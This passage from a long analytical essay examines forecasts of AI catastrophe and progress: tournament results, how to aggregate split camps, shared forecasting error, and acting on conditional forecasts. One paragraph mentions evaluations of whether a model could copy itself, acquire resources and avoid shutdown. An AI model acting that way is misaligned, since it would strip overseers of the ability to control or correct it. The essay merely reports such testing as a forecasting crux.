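|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio rises to 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030, though some of the 2030 gap may come from how people express tiny probabilities. This pattern is awkward for a laboratory deciding whether to delay its next model, because the two groups disagree most, proportionally, about the years just ahead.

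People within each group also disagreed. In the first stage, superforecasters' answers for extinction by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%. In a group of 88, the highest answer alone would raise the mean to at least 0.25%, about 2,500 times the group's final median. The institute reports medians, which a single extreme answer barely affects.

The two groups agreed much more closely on dangers with a usable historical record. Both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%. Scott Alexander notes in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten) that they also gave similar answers on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed on engineered pandemics, global nuclear war and AI, which have no precedent. We would expect this pattern from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about reference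 classes. It is also evidence against the idea that experts exaggerate every danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who forecast higher risk from AI also tended to forecast higher risk from nuclear weapons and biological threats. Part of the disagreement about AI risk may therefore be about how fragile the world is in general.

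Another part of the disagreement is about how soon very capable AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked people to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labor, or that AI had transformed the world as profoundly. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts, though the higher figures cover extinction from any cause. For anyone who now thinks such AI is nearly certain before 2070, the higher pair is the better starting point, and those two estimates differ by a factor of six rather than nine.

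### Why four months of argument changed so little

The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 only because the experts became less worried, since the superforecasters moved slightly away from them. Karger doubts that the narrowing is statistically sound, because participants had read each other's forecasts and AI was in the news during the tournament.

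This result counts against applying evidence from forecasting tournaments to one-off AI strategy decisions. Teamwork made forecasts more accurate in the Good Judgment Project, but those teams saw their scores as questions resolved, so people with bad arguments eventually learned they were wrong. Participants in the new tournament could not get that feedback on questions about 2100.

The organizers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), give a similar explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They say the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face less risk of an embarrassing score. In support, they report that the people most convinced of AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones,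 and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

The first of those findings has another possible explanation. Someone who expects AI's effects to grow exponentially will also make ordinary forecasts for next year and extreme ones for 2100. Karger made much the same point in the interview, saying that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start. The second finding is better evidence of bias, because these people were wrong about something the organizers could check.

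Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the reasoning had faded. That participant's team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whom Alexander quotes, thought the organizers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to argue about a few central points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

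### Objections to the sample and the analysis

Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement consider preventing extinction from AI a leading priority. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. The institute had classified applicants by their publications and work history, so an "AI expert" could be someone who wrote about AI risk but didn't build AI systems.

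Karger gave reasons to suspect the opposite biases as well. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend dozens of hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they weren't interested because they thought the experts were wrong. If such people were missing from both groups, representative samples would have been even further apart. Karger replied that the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier expert surveys. He had no comparison for the superforecasters because nobody had asked such a group before.

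About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant suggested that the experts' departures and teams' loyalty to their own side contributed to the stalemate.

The Unjournal, an organization that commissions public reviews of research, published *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the reviews with the paper's two versions, lists their main criticisms. The reviewers thought that the confidence intervals didn't capture the uncertainty properly, and that the researchers should have measured how far the forecasts depended on one another. They also questioned the aggregation methods, the lack of training and the treatment of dropouts. The dependence matters because 88 superforecasters who read the same team discussions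 provide less evidence than 88 people who worked separately.

The researchers didn't reply in writing. In the version they published in 2025, they kept the same statistical approach but conceded that, after the first stage, participants could often tell who had made which forecast, and that people find it easier to change their minds in private. They suggested keeping judgments anonymous throughout the next tournament.

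The tournament's timing is also a problem, because participants made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alexander notes that the Metaculus forecast of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% over the following year. But when the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, most kept their old forecasts.

Alexander considered these objections and concluded that the disagreement was real. He had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%, far above either median, and lowered it only to 20–25%. He didn't go lower mainly because McCluskey had described the arguments as weak.

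### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, out of 172 by the Forecasting Research Institute's count. That total is higher than 59 apparently because many of the questions asked about more than one date. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

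The parity conceals differences between subjects. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems actually achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
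| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results favor the experts by about 65 to 1 if we divide the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' and multiply the ratios. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but one wave of progress in language models produced all four. If we count them as a single result and use the geometric mean of the ratios, they favor the experts by about 3 to 1, though the results surprised both groups.

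Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

Superforecasters were far more accurate than ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, but in this tournament they had no detectable overall lead over subject experts, even on questions that resolved within three years. This weakens the case for a funder to prefer superforecasters when choosing a panel.

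The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. A median isn't mathematically guaranteed to be more accurate, so this is real evidence, and the tournament's best, that the benefit of aggregation carries over to questions about AI, weapons and climate two or three years ahead. There was also weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it didn't beat extending the current trend. On questions with a trend, a laboratory might therefore have done as well by extending it as by aggregating forecasts, but AI extinction has no trend to extend.

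Accuracy on the resolved questions had close to zero correlation with views on each long-run risk, so it didn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, which the organizers had hoped it would. This weakens the fourth premise of the inference from tournaments, that someone can tell whose judgment deserves weight. It also undercuts a popular argument for dismissing AI risk. The tournament doesn't support preferring 0.38% to 3% on the grounds that superforecasters have the better record, because its more accurate participants were no less worried.

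But 38 questions are too few to rule out a moderate link between forecasting skill and views on AI risk. Most people answered only some of them, and many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, which do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose each person's score was about as reliable as a season's ranking in the Good Judgment Project, where ordinary forecasters' ranks had a correlation of 0.38 from one season to the next. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as about 0.3 × √0.38, or 0.18. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so a true correlation of 0.3 could easily have gone unnoticed.

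More questions of the same kind might not help much either. Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third and found that the two groups' short-range forecasts were very similar. If both groups expect the same thing by 2024, what happens by then can't show which is right about 2100. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, concedes that at least some of the questions failed as early warnings for this reason.

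Reciprocal scores did favor the skeptics. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts gave a median estimate of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. But as Hadshar explains, superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members talk to each other a lot. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts.

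The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favor the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he hasn't. Other questions cover American spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the number of major public health emergencies. The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk, which would test the third premise more directly than any short-range score.

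### A second attempt with fewer people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, this time only on AI risk. It chose 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about the risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, over eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls.

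The skeptics and the concerned group estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started taking notice of AI after GPT-4, not because of anything the skeptics said. Members of each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so the complaints about comment threads and scattered attention probably don't explain much of the groups' failure to agree the first time.

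The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

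Coherence limits how much any question can narrow the expected gap between the two sides. Someone who expects, on average, to be more worried after hearing an answer should be more worried already. Each side therefore expects its own forecast to stay the same on average, and a question can narrow the expected gap only if the two sides disagree about the answer. They did disagree here, and the skeptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1%. But the finding would raise the skeptics' estimate of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 1%, still far below 20%.

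The groups were much closer about the distant future, and they disagreed more about when AI would become dangerous than about whether it ever would. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. This fits the first tournament, where the ratio between the two camps' forecasts shrank over longer horizons.

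The two groups also started from different assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group relied on what happened to large animals after humans arrived, the same comparison that produced Freitas-Groff's highest estimates. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics doubted were much use for forecasting. This is close to the difference between sequence thinking and cluster thinking. A funder who averages the two groups' forecasts because cluster thinking recommends it is therefore partly averaging their views on whether to trust cluster thinking.

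### What an average of two camps means

The average of the two camps' forecasts depends heavily on how it is calculated. Suppose for simplicity that everyone gives their own camp's median. The last column gives the geometric mean of everyone's odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), converted back to a probability.

| Who is in the group | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters (0.38%) and 29 AI experts (3%) | 1.0% | 0.38% | 0.64% |
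| The same two camps, with equal numbers | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 11 skeptics (0.12%) and 11 concerned (20%) | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 12 skeptics and 11 concerned | 9.6% | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| 11 skeptics and 12 concerned | 10.5% | 20% | 1.9% |

The median is least suitable when a group splits into two camps. Adding one skeptic to the follow-up project would lower the median from 10% to 0.12%, and adding one concerned person would raise it to 20%. Real answers are more scattered, so the jump would usually be smaller, but the median would still largely follow whichever camp had more members. The institute's use of the median makes sense within each camp, where it limits the effect of answers like 21.9%.

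The other two rules are more stable because they answer different questions. The mean suits someone who thinks that one camp is right and doesn't know which. If the funder gives the concerned group a chance *w* of being right, the probability of catastrophe is

*w* × 20% + (1 − *w*) × 0.12%

which is 10% when *w* is one-half and 2.1% when *w* is one-tenth. The skeptics' own number hardly affects the result. Almost everything depends on *w*, and neither tournament provides it.

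The geometric mean of odds suits someone who thinks both camps are estimating the same quantity and are wrong by similar factors in opposite directions. It gives 1.7%, where the odds are about 14 times the skeptics' and one-fourteenth of the concerned group's. Conveniently, if both camps later see evidence that multiplies their odds by the same factor, the average changes by that factor too. But the case for this rule depends mostly on the assumption of opposite errors, which Karger warns against because both camps could be too high or both too low.

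The gap between the camps is too large for noise to explain. The median probability of extinction from all causes was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was only about twice the lower end for the superforecasters' median, and about three times the lower end for the experts'. Even if dependence between participants makes those intervals too narrow, recruiting more people of the same kinds probably wouldn't bring the camps together. Members of at least one camp must share an error, and averaging across camps cancels it only if the other camp is wrong in the opposite direction.

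The mean of the two camps' forecasts still scores at least as well as the camps do on average, because the equation applies to any set of forecasts. This gives a funder with no idea whom to believe a reason to use the mean rather than pick a camp by coin toss. It isn't a reason to think that the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near 10%, which is far from both camps' medians.

Karger recommends keeping the numbers separate and checking whether a decision would change if the risk were 3% rather than 0.3%. Clancy treats the tournament as "the gold standard" for estimating the danger of biological catastrophe, yet some of his conclusions about the value of science depend on which group's forecasts he uses. Other decisions depend less on that choice. With 8 billion people alive, a measure that removed one-hundredth of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 would save an expected 304,000 lives on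 the superforecasters' median and 2.4 million on the experts'. If saving 304,000 lives justifies the measure's cost, it is worth taking on either forecast.

The participants' spending choices suggest that some real decisions are of this kind. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. They put nuclear weapons first only when the organizers asked them, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending money on these risks. But these answers are about which risk deserves more money, not what to do about it. The main questions were about how likely each disaster was, not how a policy such as delaying a training run would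 change the odds. Morris lists forecasts that depend on policy among the institute's aims for the next tournament.

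## Errors that AI forecasters share

The fifth premise of the inference from tournaments is that forecasters go wrong in different directions. The existential risk tournament is a problem for this premise, because the members of at least one of its two camps must share an error. Forecasts of AI progress can help test the premise, because many of them can now be checked against what happened.

### How shared error limits an average

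Suppose *n* people forecast a quantity that runs from 0 to 1, such as next year's top score on an AI benchmark. Each person's error is the sum of a bias *b*, which is the same for everyone, and a random part, which has a variance of *s*² and averages zero over many questions. The random parts of any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The expected squared error of the mean forecast is

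*b*² + *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The bracket comes from squaring the average of the random parts. This produces *n*² products, each divided by *n*². Of these, *n* are squares of one person's random part and average *s*². The other *n*(*n* − 1) are products of two different people's random parts and average *rs*². Only the term (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks as the group grows.

With *s* = 0.2, the expected squared errors are:

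| Bias and correlation | One forecaster | Mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0, *r* = 0 | 0.040 | 0.0004 |
| *b* = 0, *r* = 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| *b* = 0.2, *r* = 0 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| *b* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.060 |

With no bias and no correlation, averaging a hundred people's forecasts cuts the error to a hundredth. In the last row, it cuts the error by only a quarter. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred people's forecasts removes about as much noise as averaging two independent ones.

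Bias and correlation are both forms of shared error. Biased forecasters err in the same direction year after year, while those with correlated errors may all be too high one year and all too low the next.

A funder can't see either one in a single set of forecasts. In the last row, the hundred forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, because the shared error moves them all together without adding to the spread. A funder who treated them as independent would estimate the standard error of their mean at 1.4 points, but the mean's typical error would be about 25 points.

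### Early contests and surveys

Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, organized one of the first forecasting contests on AI benchmarks. In August 2021, paid forecasters predicted scores for each of the next four years. For June 2022, they predicted 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best model scored 50.3%, about what they had expected for 2025. They also underestimated the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, predicting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%. But they slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberately misleading pictures, predicting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

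A review published by Open Philanthropy found a similar mixture of errors in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. If they had simply expected too little of AI, their forecasts should have been too low on all of these.

Surveys of AI researchers cover much longer horizons. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading conferences when machines will outperform humans at every task. The median date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The 2023 survey also had about four times as many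 participants, from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the shift may come from asking different people.

Random noise can't explain much of a 13-year shift in a group this large. If 2047 is closer to the truth, most of the 2022 respondents predicted dates that were too late by a similar amount, and surveying more of them would only have produced a more precise estimate of the wrong date. If the true date is after 2060, the 2023 respondents shared an error instead.

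The wording of a question can also push every answer in the same direction. The 2023 respondents' median date for the full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later than their date for machines that outperform humans at every task. The two ideas aren't identical, but Sarma and colleagues say that different framings of the same definition can also shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. The results also depend on analysts' judgment. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts have to choose a curve to fit to each person's answers and a way to combine the curves. A poor choice affects the result however many people respond.

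### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

More recent forecasts come from LEAP, the survey whose organizers initially reported its vote-share forecasts as probabilities. Its panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy makes forecasts every month (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In the first results, the median expert expected AI to use 7% of American electricity and assist with 18% of work hours by 2030.

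The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The median expert put the chance at 20.4% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The panel's 60 superforecasters had a median of 20.5% for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The two groups' 2030 forecasts will have almost the same error whatever happens, so their agreement would not have given a funder confirmation that either was right.

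In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, found with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

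The panel's question hasn't resolved because it depends on the Clay Institute, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. For a yes by the end of 2030, someone has to publish a suitable version of the Riemann proof by the end of 2028, which may be difficult. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, says that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Five specialists would also have to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably indispensable. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

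A forecast of 20.4% will score 0.63 if the question resolves yes and 0.04 if it resolves no. Which way it resolves may depend more on publishing than on what AI can do. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40% for 2030. He thought the question's detailed rules might explain why others gave lower forecasts. He added that some may not have seen the head of Google DeepMind's statement that a solution could be about a year and a half away. So the panel's 20% doesn't by itself show that its members misjudged AI.

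Other forecasts of mathematical progress are harder to excuse. Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is a stricter question because it requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. The median forecast from 17 people was December 2035.

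The panel's forecasts were also too low on several measures that resolve quickly. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the scores suggest, but the forecast date for reaching 33% was still about five years too late.

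In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

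Todd's scorecard adds two economic measures. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. The scorecard is informal, and Todd had a public position to defend, because Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But Todd's own benchmark forecasts were also too low. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% in September.

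The panel has since raised its expectations slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 that 264 people made in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. They used a ten-level scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individuals didn't all move in the same direction, even though they had seen the same nine months of news. Among these people and the public participants who also answered twice, about 15% raised their estimate by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

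Experts and superforecasters also both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

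### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The forecasters who expected the fastest progress have made errors in the other direction. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the Metaculus crowd all moved their expected dates for human-level AI later. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again, as did other prominent forecasters who revised their dates then. The quick reversal suggests that they may have overreacted together, which would be a correlated error rather than a steady bias. Moving together isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because forecasters should all respond to the same news.

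Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they compared its early predictions with what happened. They estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and revised the estimate to about 75% in July. The estimate depends on how they average the predictions. In February, they got 58% to 66% when they gave each category of prediction equal weight, and 75% when they averaged the individual predictions.

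Some of the scenario's largest errors were about AI's usefulness to programmers. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also concluded that they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research when they wrote the scenario. But OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than they predicted.

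Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the same mixture of errors in a larger test, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most came through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, a group that explains AI progress, and half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
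|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity problems (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted FrontierMath scores well, whereas Todd's later forecast was far too low. But they overestimated SWE-bench scores, as Lifland and Kokotajlo had. They also expected three times as much public concern as there was and underestimated revenue by nearly half. Those with shorter timelines were no more accurate than the rest.

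Prominent predictions about jobs have often been too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five such predictions by September 2026 and graded four as misses. The misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and join the workforce as agents that year. The site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, so its count is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

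### Why forecasters err together

Some shared errors come from the information organizers supply. The survey's revenue figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's numbers from August 2024, but by the end of that year the three companies' revenue was already about $6.4 billion. Anyone who multiplied the survey's figure by an expected growth rate therefore started about a quarter too low. Recruiting more forecasters would not have fixed this, because they would have started from the same figure.

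That explains only part of the miss. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year because it had been growing that fast. It grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion, so even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. People who disagree about nearly everything else about AI can share this kind of error because they work from the same history. Even *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

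Todd made a related mistake with benchmarks. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. This followed cluster thinking and was reasonable on the evidence available, but it guaranteed that the forecast would be too slow if the faster trend continued, which it did. Todd also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as a natural next step after a rise from 2% to 4%, although growth at the same proportional rate would double the score from 10% to 20%.

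Selection into the field may also bias AI forecasts, but its effect is harder to measure. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it and to read a newsletter about forecasting it. Three-quarters of the respondents to the 2025 survey thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform all human workers would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their near-term forecasts were too high on some measures and too low on others, so selection didn't consistently bias those forecasts in one direction. It could still bias their forecasts of catastrophe, which nobody can check in the same way.

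### What can reduce shared error

A laboratory that already has a hundred forecasts usually gains more from one source with different errors than from another hundred people like the first. Take the group with *b* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, whose mean has an expected squared error of 0.060. Suppose the laboratory averages that mean with the output of a trend model that has no bias, is as noisy as one forecaster and makes errors unrelated to the group's. The combined bias falls to 0.1. The combined variance is a quarter of the sum of the two variances, so the expected squared error is

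0.1² + (0.0202 + 0.04)/4 ≈ 0.025

The single model therefore removes more error than the last 99 forecasters did. But if the model shares the group's bias, the error falls only to 0.055. A model that projects last year's revenue growth has the same error that many people made in the 2025 survey. To be useful, a model has to use data the forecasters neglected, such as the number of chips companies have ordered, or a scale that makes steady progress easier to see.

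Trend models did well in the 2022 tournament, where the median forecast failed to beat a simple extension of current trends. Their errors are also easier to trace, because anyone can rerun the calculation with a different growth rate. Sarma and colleagues recommend that people outside the organizations that build influential models test the models' assumptions and compare the predictions with events.

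Sarma and colleagues also want to bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and people who study complex systems. LEAP's results suggest that mixing professions may not be enough. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups, of 68 to 119 people, may be too small to reveal moderate differences, but economists on the panel apparently add little that computer scientists don't. Outsiders might help more if they started from different evidence, such as how long factories took to adopt electric motors, and made their forecasts before seeing anyone else's.

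Mixing people with opposite leanings can help too. LEAP's panel tended to underestimate the pace of benchmark progress and *AI 2027* tended to overestimate it, so averaging their forecasts would probably have canceled some error. Averaging would have helped much less with revenue, which both underestimated. Organizers can also give different wordings of a question to randomly chosen groups and average the results, so that no single framing affects every answer.

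If a group keeps making the same error, someone can measure it and correct for it. Lifland and Kokotajlo do this by stretching the timeline for the remaining events in *AI 2027* to match the observed pace. At 65% of the original speed, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow. The correction depends on a pace estimate they revised by ten percentage points in five months, and it assumes the scenario has the right events in the right order.

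## From a forecast to an action whose effect could reverse

A laboratory that had removed every shared error from its forecasts would still have to decide how to act on them. Suppose it knows that its next model, trained on schedule, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Delaying six weeks for more safety work might cut that to 9% or leave it at 10%. It might even raise it to 11%, if a less careful rival used the time to get ahead. The laboratory has a reason to delay only in the first case, and it can't tell from the 10% forecast which case it is in.

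The decision depends on the difference between two probabilities:

benefit of delaying = P(catastrophe | do(train now)) − P(catastrophe | do(delay))

The "do" means that someone brings about the condition rather than observing it. If a delay would cut one laboratory's risk from 0.5% to 0.2%, that laboratory has more reason to wait than one whose risk would be 10% with or without a delay.

This is a problem for the sixth premise of the inference from tournaments, that better probabilities give better choices. Sarma and colleagues think the problem partly explains why officials have made so little use of forecasts. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic strategies.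 They also point out that two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably choose differently, because their values, options and constraints differ.

### What a conditional forecast leaves out

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if some action or event happens. A funder could ask a panel for the chance of an AI catastrophe if a laboratory delays its next model and the chance if it doesn't, then subtract one from the other. But the laboratory's choice is also evidence about the world, because a laboratory that delays has probably seen something worrying.

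Suppose the next model is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and the laboratory's private tests are a good but imperfect guide to which it is. Suppose also that a delay would cut the risk by a quarter in either case.

| | Dangerous model | Fairly safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the laboratory delays | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a delay | 10% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a delay | 7.5% | 1.5% |

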